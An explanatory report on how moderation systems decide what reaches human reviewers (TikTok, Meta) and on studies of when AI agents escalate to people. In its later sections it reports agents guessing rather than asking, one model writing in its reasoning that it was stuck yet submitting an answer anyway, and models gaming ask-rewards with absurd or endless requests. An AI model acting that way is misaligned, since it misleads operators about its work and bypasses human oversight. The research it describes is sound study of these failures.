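The best evidence on the use of view counts to trigger human review comes from a lawsuit against TikTok. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that software typically made the first check of a video, and that human moderators carried out later rounds only if the video had a certain number of views. Kentucky's attorney general had sued TikTok in October 2024 over harm to teenagers and blacked out the passages of the complaint about TikTok's internal documents, but reporters found that they could copy the hidden text. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr read the passages before a judge sealed the complaint.

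Andrew Kaung, who used to work at TikTok, has said that this number was once 10,000 and that it applied to videos that the software had neither removed nor flagged and that no user had reported.

Checking a video takes about the same time whether it has 100 viewers or 100,000, so moderators protect more people by starting with the popular ones. Authors also have a harder time disguising a video's reach than its wording, because the platform counts the views itself.

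But the rule lets harmful videos get many views before a moderator looks at them. If the threshold is 10,000 views and 500 harmful videos each stop at 8,000, people will have watched them four million times without any reaching review. Allyn and colleagues describe a TikTok study that found self-harm videos that had more than 75,000 views before the company identified and removed them. The threshold can't fully explain this, because the study also found that some suicide and self-harm content had got past the first rounds of human moderation.

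Choosing videos for review by view count can also miss harm that comes from one person watching many similar videos. The Kentucky Attorney General (2024) describes an internal TikTok study of one user's "filter bubble", the similar videos that the app keeps recommending to someone. Of 123 relevant videos, 50 never reached the second level of moderation. The complaint doesn't explain why, but they may have had too few views. One user is a very small sample, but the study illustrates how a teenager could watch dozens of harmful videos in a row, none of them popular enough for a moderator to check. TikTok's researchers noted that moderators could label more videos, but that this "requires large human efforts".

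A platform largely controls how many people see a video, because its software recommends it. It could stop recommending a video at 5,000 views until a moderator had checked it. Fewer people would then see a harmful video before it was checked, and moderators would have no more videos to review than under a review threshold of 5,000 views. However, harmless videos would be held up whenever moderators fell behind.

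Platforms could also send videos to human review based on how fast they are spreading, which would catch some harmful videos earlier. But views can also rise quickly because of a news event, or because a hostile crowd is sharing someone's post to mock it. Such a crowd can bring a lawful post to a moderator's attention without reporting it.

A video that few people watch stays below a view threshold without any effort by the person who posted it. A user who wanted to stay below the threshold could in principle spread copies over several accounts, as people do with cash deposits. The platform could respond much as the Treasury did, by adding up the views of all the copies. The published accounts of the Kentucky documents don't show that users were doing this deliberately.

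TikTok did know something about what its moderation missed. Allyn and colleagues list internal "leakage" rates, the share of rule-breaking content that the company failed to remove, for several kinds of content that endanger children. Most were between 30% and 50%, and one was 100%. TikTok could only have calculated these rates by examining content it had left up. The samples may have been small, since percentages such as 35.71% and 39.13% match 5 out of 14 and 9 out of 23. TikTok's spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

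TikTok's published figures were less informative. New Hampshire's lawyers point out that its quarterly enforcement reports give the percentage of removed videos that the company took down "proactively". Suppose users post 10,000 videos that break the rules, and TikTok removes 6,000, including 5,880 on its own initiative. The proactive rate is 98%. If it removed only 3,000, including 2,940 on its own initiative, the rate would still be 98%, but TikTok would have missed 7,000 videos instead of 4,000. According to Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024), the Kentucky complaint alleges that TikTok had called some of its own published moderation figures "largely misleading".

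Parents and regulators would have learned far more from a published leakage rate and the size of the sample behind it. TikTok would have needed to include a random sample of videos with few views, since a view threshold leaves those out. That sample could also turn up lawful videos that the recommendation software had wrongly held back. These videos get few views and stay below the threshold, so no moderator sees them and corrects the mistake.

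## Meta: changing which posts reach a human moderator

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has changed how posts reach its moderators at least three times since 2019, without any user having to game the rules. In 2019 it cut back on reviewing users' complaints about hate speech. In 2025 it began relying more on user reports before acting on less serious violations. By June 2026 language models had taken over about half of the reviews people used to do. Meta regularly publishes figures on its moderation, so outsiders can at least ask which figures rose or fell after each change and whether harm rose or fell with them.

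### Proactive rate and prevalence

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines the *proactive rate* as the share of the items Meta acted on that it found before any user reported them. Like TikTok's version, the rate leaves out posts that the company never caught.

*Prevalence* is the estimated share of content views that are of violating content. If 10 of 10,000 views show a violating post, prevalence is 0.10%. Meta has traditionally measured it by sampling views and having people label the posts, sometimes with two labellers per post and a third to settle disagreements. Facebook (2019) preferred prevalence because the sample can include posts that no classifier or user flagged. The measure leaves out private messages, and because it is an average, it can hide a small group of people who see a great deal of abuse.

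An operator can raise its proactive rate by reviewing fewer user reports. Suppose software removes 800 hateful posts in a month before anyone reports them, and moderators remove 200 more after reviewing 1,000 reports. The next month users post and report just as much, but moderators have time to review only 200 of the reports.

| | Removed by software | Reports reviewed | Removed after a report | Proactive rate |
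|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Second month | 800 | 200 | 40 | 95% |

The software is no better than before, and 160 hateful posts that moderators would have removed stay up. Even if the software had got worse and found only 700 posts, the rate would still round to 95%. Prevalence would rise as people viewed the extra 160 posts, though perhaps too little to notice in a sample.

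Meta acknowledges that the proactive rate can change for reasons other than better detection. It gives the example of a spam attack of 10 million posts with the same malicious link, which would temporarily raise the rate if Meta spotted the link before users did.

The proactive rate can also change because Meta changes how it counts. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) says the company used to treat every comment under a reported post as reported too. In the third quarter of 2023 it began counting only comments that users had reported directly, and the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation. Meta had already made the definition stricter in late 2022. It disclosed both changes, but someone looking only at the chart could easily mistake the 2023 rise for better detection.

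### 2019: fewer complaints about hate speech reviewed

In October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents, that Facebook had done something very similar with hate speech. Fox Business' republication of the article, *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, contrasts executives' long-standing promises about AI with their own engineers' doubts. According to Citi Newsroom's summary of the Journal's findings, in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints, which "inflated the apparent success of the technology" in its public figures. The likely motive was to save money, since ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* puts the cost of human review at $2 million a week that year.

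The cut in reviews can't explain most of the improvement, though. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gives a proactive rate of 23.6% for the last quarter of 2017 and about 95% for November 2020, and the rate passed 97% the following year. At 23.6%, software finds 236 posts for every 764 that moderators remove after a user report. To reach 97% without finding any more posts, Facebook would have had to cut those 764 removals to about seven. Detection almost certainly got much better, and the cut in reviews then made it look better still, though it is hard to determine from outside by how much.

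The documents also contained a March 2021 estimate by Facebook staff that its automated removals covered posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of all views of hate speech. For violence and incitement, The Next Web (2021) gives a figure of 0.6%. A proactive rate of 97% is compatible with these figures because it excludes the posts that Facebook left up.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), denying that the company had misrepresented its progress. He agreed that the proactive rate doesn't show what Facebook misses, and said people should judge the company by prevalence, which for hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05% of views. He also argued that removal is only one tool. Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that describe or condemn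 hate speech, and it may show doubtful posts to fewer people or send them to a reviewer instead.

This answers the 3% to 5% figure well, because a hateful post that hardly anyone sees does less harm, and counts of removals don't reflect that. It answers the charge about 2019 poorly, because Rosen's post doesn't mention the cut in complaint reviews, and a fall over three quarters ending in 2021 can't show whether people saw more hate speech after a change two years earlier. Facebook had also cited the proactive rate in 2020 as a sign of advances in its AI, so readers who took it that way were interpreting it as the company had.

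Outside checks did not remove the problem. An advisory group that Facebook consulted found the proactive rate and prevalence reasonable measures, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). The accounting firm EY later audited the figures. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covers the company's controls over preparing the metrics and how it calculates them. An auditor checking these can confirm that 800 out of 840 is 95%, but has no reason to ask why moderators removed only 40 posts after a report.

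### January 2025: more confidence before removal

In January 2025 Meta changed its approach to reduce wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so at least 200,000 a day may have broken no rule.

Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and required more confidence before its other systems could remove a post. In some cases it added more layers of review. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* says Meta would review these violations only when users reported them, and suggests this might be the most important of that month's changes.

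Raising the threshold for removal can increase human review, unlike raising the threshold for review itself. Suppose software removes posts that score above 90 and sends those between 70 and 90 to moderators. If the operator raises the removal threshold to 95, posts between 90 and 95 also go to moderators. Waiting for user reports reduces human review. A bullying post that scores 85 now stays up until somebody complains, instead of going to a moderator, and there may never be a complaint if it was posted in a group whose members all enjoy the joke.

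The proactive rate and the number of removals both fell in many policy areas in early 2025, as expected when a company looks for fewer violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter, its lowest figure since 2018. Meta had also dropped some rules, including restrictions on certain criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so prevalence excludes them however many people see them.

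Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. By the next quarter it had cut weekly mistakes by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Both figures are based on the number of mistakes, and a company that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy will also make half as many mistaken removals. Social Media Today linked Meta's new approach to fewer mistakes, but also to potentially more exposure to harmful posts.

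A better measure of accuracy is *precision*, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the share of removals that were mistaken had probably fallen, but by much less than 75%. If that share fell from 15% to 10%, for example, removals would also have to fall by more than 60% for the number of mistakes to drop by 75%. The comparison is rough because the 75% is for the United States and the precision figures are global.

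The reduction in mistakes still benefits the people whose posts stayed up. But Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company measures precision by labelling a sample of the content it acted on. Like the yield of a review queue, precision therefore leaves out the violating posts that were missed, and an operator can raise it by removing only the most blatant posts.

Prevalence is therefore the figure to watch for harm. Meta said in May 2025 that it had remained largely unchanged for most problems, with small increases in bullying and in violent content on Facebook. The increase in violent content, from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, is small as a share of everything people see, but it means roughly 40% more views of such content. Meta attributed it partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes. Later reports give these figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook:

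| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in a year and a half, but the increase in what people actually saw is hard to determine. Meta attributes the jump in the third quarter of 2025 largely to better training and procedures for the people who label the samples. If so, the labellers had probably been missing a lot of violent content, and the figures Meta used in May to show that little had changed were too low. Having the retrained labellers relabel an old sample would show how much of the rise was real,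 but Meta's report doesn't include such a comparison.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments in proactive detection, which by Meta's account cut views of violent content by about a fifth in one quarter. If so, loosening detection in early 2025 could well have noticeably increased them. But we can't attribute the whole increase to the January changes, since wars and disasters also affect what people share.

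### 2026: language models take over reviews

In early 2025 Meta was already using large language models to remove posts from review queues before a moderator saw them, when a model was highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This added another threshold that determined which posts reached a moderator. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules, and a model removes 500 of them, including 20 violations. The share of reviewed posts that break the rules rises from 20% to 36%, but no moderator sees the 20 violations the model removed. The change is still worthwhile if moderators use the time saved to review 500 other posts and find more than 20 violations there, but not if Meta employs fewer moderators instead.

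In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy each system only once that system consistently did better than current methods. People would still handle the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta said users could still appeal decisions about individual posts, but it did not promise that a person would decide those appeals.

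In early results, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, though no total is given to show what share of attempts this was. In one case the AI stopped an account takeover by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person looking at each change separately might have missed it. Automation could also spare people from looking at graphic images all day.

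The *Financial Times* reported in June that the change was well under way. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had taken over roughly half of all human review requests, and Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten requests for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality. An insider told the newspaper that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that such a fast rollout had too little oversight.

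The *Guardian* published similar complaints on 25 November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee had tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff said the AI struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that its systems make fewer mistakes than people and that users can appeal.

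These employees are anonymous and gave no error counts, and they have reason to dislike a system that is replacing their colleagues. But Meta's published averages don't rule out what they described.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence is its statement to both newspapers that, on average, its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would make 87 of them and remove 990 posts correctly, so the share of removals that were correct would rise modestly, from 90% to about 92%. If the moderators' 900 correct removals were half of all the violations, the AI would still miss 810.

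Meta hasn't said how many posts it tested or how it chose them. If they came from the moderators' queues, the test leaves out violations that no software or user had flagged. A random sample would include those violations, but it would have to be very large, because at a prevalence of 0.10% only about 100 in every 100,000 views are of violating posts.

It matters just as much who decided the correct answers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the 13% comes from that kind of comparison, the humans who did worse were presumably ordinary moderators, and the result means that the AI agrees with the experienced reviewers more often than ordinary moderators do. This is sensible to test, but any error the AI shares with the experienced reviewers counts as a correct answer.

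An average can also hide worse results for some users. Suppose the test has 900 posts in English and 100 in other languages, and moderators get a tenth of each group wrong:

| | Mistakes by moderators | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 posts in English | 90 | 72 |
| 100 posts in other languages | 10 | 15 |
| All posts | 100 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more mistakes outside English, so Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but coverage doesn't measure how well the systems moderate each language. Error rates for each language would settle much of this argument, but Meta's account of its testing doesn't include them.

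The model may have changed as well. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta quoted the same 13% and 10% figures in June and November. In November it called them the results of its latest tests, without naming the model. Results for Gemini might not hold for Muse Spark.

Replacing many reviewers with one model also means that a single fault can affect every post the model judges, rather than just one careless moderator's queue. At the end of 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has raised the possibility of systematic errors affecting millions of decisions, according to OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).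 Once somebody notices a fault, a central fix can also reach every post at once.

### Training on human decisions while people make fewer of them

According to The Decoder, Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained this way can still be more accurate than those reviewers. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. A model that learns from thousands of decisions can average out individual mistakes in much the same way.

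A model that learns the majority's answer can't average out a mistake that most reviewers share. Suppose 70% of reviewers wrongly treat a friendly phrase in some dialect as a slur. The model will remove the phrase every time, so the error rate for those posts rises from 70% to 100%. Before, three in ten of those posts would have stayed up, and the disagreement between reviewers might have alerted someone at Meta.

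New human decisions could correct such errors, but Meta now needs fewer human decisions for its everyday work. If AI handles 90% of 10,000 review requests, people decide the other 1,000, which Meta intends to be the most sensitive and difficult. Moderators would then see few of the ordinary posts in which new slang first appears. As with the card-fraud model, an error can last because nobody checks the cases where it occurs.

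Appeals supply some new labels, but mainly for wrongful removals, because an author whose abusive post stays up has nothing to appeal. User reports used to cover missed violations, but they do so less well if a language model also decides the reports. The model may miss the same coded threat that the detection software missed, and then no moderator sees the report.

Meta can avoid this by paying people to label posts for training and testing, even when it doesn't need them to decide those posts. It says people will keep training and evaluating the models. Language models that follow a written policy may also need fewer examples, and Meta has trained some on its Community Standards. A small, carefully labeled random sample could be more useful for training and testing than a much larger number of decisions from the review queue.

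Meta has also begun to change the samples behind prevalence, which were one such source of human labels. In March 2026 it announced that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This could be cheaper and allow larger samples. But suppose that 100,000 sampled views include 100 of violating posts, and the AI detects only 60 of them. Measured prevalence would be 0.06%, instead of the 0.10% that human labellers would report if they spotted all 100. If Meta used similar AI for enforcement and removed everything it detected, measured prevalence would fall to zero even though 40 of the 100 violating views remained.

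The next report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of 2026. In it, Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. If AI also helped to label the samples, some of that fall may be posts that both the language models and the labelling AI failed to recognise as nudity or sexual activity.

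## AI agents that decide when to ask a person

Meta's staff can set a threshold for sending posts to a moderator. An AI agent that writes code or processes loan applications often has no separate threshold, because the model that does the work also decides whether to ask a person. The operator can read the questions the agent asked, but there is no list of the questions it should have asked and didn't.

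Two experiments from 2026 avoided this problem. In one, researchers gave models an estimate of how accurate a prediction would be and recorded when the models escalated. In the other, researchers removed facts from programming tasks and counted how many of the missing facts the agents asked for.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost formula gives the best threshold, also measured the thresholds that language models apply when nobody has set one. The models had to predict four kinds of recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

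Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a hint, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loans, and made a prediction. In the second, it received its own prediction and had to either act on it or escalate to a human. The percentage in the hint varied between cases, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy.

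All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but they started from very different levels. The table gives the accuracy at which each model escalates half its cases, estimated from a straight line fitted to its results. The last column uses the cost formula to work out what an error would have to cost for that threshold to be right.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error |
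|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line stays above one half even when the prediction is certain to be right. These numbers are rough because the fitted line is straight, while several models' real curves went up and down.

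The prompt in this part of the experiment didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who deploys one of these models also gets its threshold. At the earlier prices of $5 for a review and $100 for an error, a model should act without review only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini would act on most predictions that are only 60% likely to be right, at an expected cost of $40 each.

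Model size doesn't help predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but the smaller GPT-5 model escalates more than the larger one. An operator who upgraded from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would move the threshold from 91% to 53% without changing any settings. None of the eight models is a current flagship, so the spread between them is probably a better guide to today's agents than any single figure.

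The researchers then removed the hints, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate from how often the model escalated. For example, if a model escalated 30% of one type of case without a hint, and had also escalated 30% when told its accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its estimate. They then compared the estimate with the model's actual accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

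The inference assumes that a model without a hint escalates for the same reasons as a model with one, which may not be true. The inferred estimates still show why an average is a poor check on calibration. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80% and its average accuracy was 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment. An agent with these errors would waste reviewers' time on loans and let bad decisions through on comments, and the two errors would nearly cancel out in a monthly report.

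The researchers could also infer little about a model's threshold from its estimate of its own accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate, 97%, and still escalated often. So correcting an agent's overconfidence doesn't by itself set its threshold correctly.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

One remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows the share of cases in which each model chose the lower-cost option.

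| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs did almost nothing for Qwen unless the model could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen made better predictions but escalated less, and so acted on too many doubtful cases. GPT-5-mini improved with each change and improved most with both. OpenAI doesn't let users switch off this model's reasoning entirely, so it may have done some reasoning about the costs even without the extra reasoning. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 elsewhere. Even the best combination got about one decision in eight wrong.

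Fine-tuning, or further training on worked examples, did far better. Each example multiplied the error rate (100% minus the accuracy given in the hint) by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. With a hint of 91% and errors costing four times as much as a review, the result is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the model should act. If errors cost twenty times as much, the result is 1.8, so it should escalate. After this training, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

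Without the hints, the score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still did the sum correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides. The test used six cost ratios, from 2 to 50, with accuracy thresholds for acting that ran from 50% to 98%. A model that made up an accuracy of 80% would act at the lowest ratio and escalate at the four highest, and those decisions are right for a wide range of true accuracies. The true accuracy matters much only at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%. At that ratio the model was right 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

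So the training taught the model how to use an estimate of its accuracy, but not how to make one. An operator with records of similar cases could supply the estimate. When an agent is fixing a bug that nobody has seen before, there may be no similar cases.

### Programming tasks with facts missing

The other experiment had no number to read. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks from existing tests and damaged them. Half ask an agent to change the code of a real software project, and half ask it to write a database query in SQL. The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models.

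The tasks contain 1,131 deliberate gaps, between three and five in each. Some gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that never defines "quick". Others are ambiguous, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The rest are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones. The agent can't fill a gap by searching or by making a sensible guess. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not open the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

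To fill a gap, the agent must use a tool called ask_human. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers in place of a person. It compares the agent's question with a list of the gaps. If the agent asked about one of them, the tool returns the missing fact, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models almost never solved it without the tool and at least one model usually solved it when given all the facts. Failures are therefore hard to blame on a lack of programming skill. The table gives results for the four models in the main experiment. Each pair lists the database tasks first and the software tasks second. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

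| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when free to ask | Gaps asked about | Questions aimed at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%, 67% | 5%, 2% | 14%, 24% | 55%, 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86%, 67% | 17%, 1% | 23%, 27% | 54%, 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89%, 85% | 35%, 5% | 59%, 36% | 36%, 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91%, 69% | 39%, 9% | 61%, 35% | 54%, 26% |

The collapse is partly due to arithmetic. An agent has to fill every gap to solve a task, so it can be fairly good at noticing gaps and still fail most of these tasks. If it has an independent 60% chance of filling each of four gaps, it has a 13% chance of filling all four in one attempt and a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. At 80% per gap, those chances rise to 41% and 79%.

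The models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only about one question per database task, though the average task had four gaps. Gemini asked between six and seven, many of them too broad to get an answer. According to *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the company's own summary of the work, in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

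That percentage stands for 9 failures out of 20, all on database tasks and all from runs in which the agent didn't have the ask_human tool. In the runs where it could ask, the figure was 8 out of 20. That is a real weakness, but the figures are based on very few cases, which another language model sorted.

### Newer models

Scores on the benchmark have since risen a lot. In Trinh and colleagues' fuller ranking, GPT-5.5 comes first, solving 29% of all 300 tasks and asking about 53% of the gaps. In June 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page was about 28%, for Claude Opus 4.7. By October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%, apparently on the same measure.

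In the example above, going from 60% to 80% per gap more than doubled the share of tasks solved, so agents needn't have become three times better at noticing gaps for this to happen. The October list doesn't include figures for the questions, so it doesn't show whether the new models ask better questions or just more of them.

The top scores also warrant caution for two reasons. First, a score of 79.67% corresponds to 239 of 300 tasks, so it seems to include the 200 tasks that Scale has published, which a developer could have trained on deliberately or by accident. Scale says it features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but outsiders can't easily check this. Second, the two best models on Scale's ranking belong to Meta, Scale's largest known investor. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired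 its chief executive. GPT-6 Astra has no such connection and still solved about two-thirds of the tasks, so most of the improvement is probably real. Separate scores for the 100 private tasks would show how much of it is.

Progress on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary use, either. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds the model brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, and someone who writes about AI for a living presumably gives the model unusual tasks.

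### Why an agent would rather guess

Most benchmarks for agents score only the finished work. When a request has two equally plausible readings, an agent that picks one gets full marks half the time, while an agent that stops to ask gets nothing if the benchmark has nobody to answer.

The cost formula gives the same result. This kind of scoring penalizes asking a question exactly as much as being wrong, so the best threshold is 1 − 1, or zero, and an agent should never ask, however unsure it is. Training a model to score well on such tests therefore trains it to guess.

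Even when the benchmark provides answers to an agent's questions, a lucky guess scores as well as asking. Trinh and colleagues argue that high scores then encourage companies to deploy agents whose guesses go wrong in real work. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. It shows that models guess, but not that they learned to guess because of the scoring. Testing that would require training the same model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong guesses.

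An agent rewarded for asking questions can collect the reward without needing the answers. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a test in which a model must request something, such as moving an object that blocks the view, before it can answer. Almost none of the 22 models did this well. The researchers then replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch. Models that had seemed good at asking chose the absurd requests just as readily, and one increased its rate from 37% to 49%. When the prompt hinted that they should ask, models in 16% of cases kept making requests until they hit the limit, which a count of requests would have recorded as an improvement.

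The same researchers got better results by training two small models with a higher reward for a correct answer than for a request. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a request earns 0.4 and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that maximises its points will ask whenever its chance of being right is below 40%. The reward for asking therefore sets the escalation threshold, and if it were as high as the reward for a correct answer, the agent would ask every time. After training, both models beat all 22 others, but they scored only 37% and 39%.

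Some rewards can't teach a model to ask questions if it never asks any. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes one that scores each question by how much the answer improves the agent's chance of reaching the right result. The model learns nothing from this reward in an attempt without questions, because there is no question to score. The method therefore adds a separate bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous.

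### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues designed a score for asking that is meant to penalise silence and pestering alike. *Ask-F1* combines recall, here the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, here the share of its questions that were aimed at a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't make up for very low precision with high recall. If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions and hits four of the gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%. An agent that hit the same four gaps with only five questions would score 80%.

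But Ask-F1 leaves out the cost of questions and failures. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks two questions, fills a gap with each, and guesses the rest. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. Another agent asks twelve questions and fills all four gaps, so its precision is 33%, its recall is 100% and its Ask-F1 is 50%. If each question costs $5 of somebody's time and a failed task costs $100, the first agent's two questions and failure cost $110. The second agent's twelve questions cost $60 and it can finish the task, yet its Ask-F1 is lower.

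If each question cost $50, the first agent would be cheaper. A question can hold up a long job and pull a supervisor away from other work, as Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out in *LHAW*, so $50 isn't absurd. A score that priced questions and errors would serve both operators. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach, weighting escalation decisions by their cost.

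### Training an agent to ask

Ask-F1 is awkward to train on directly, because the agent gets its score only at the end, and the score doesn't show which questions raised it. Trinh and colleagues therefore used a simpler reward. A question aimed at a gap adds 0.3, and a question that is irrelevant or about a gap already filled subtracts 0.1. At the end, the agent also gets the share of the gaps it has found, so finding three out of four adds 0.75. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task.

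The reward also has a gate, which sets the final amount to zero unless the agent has found at least one gap. As written, the gate makes no difference, because an agent that has found no gaps has found 0% of them and would get zero anyway. Trinh and colleagues say the gate stops the agent from learning never to ask, but the rest of the reward already discourages silence, because silence earns nothing and a reasonable question earns something on average.

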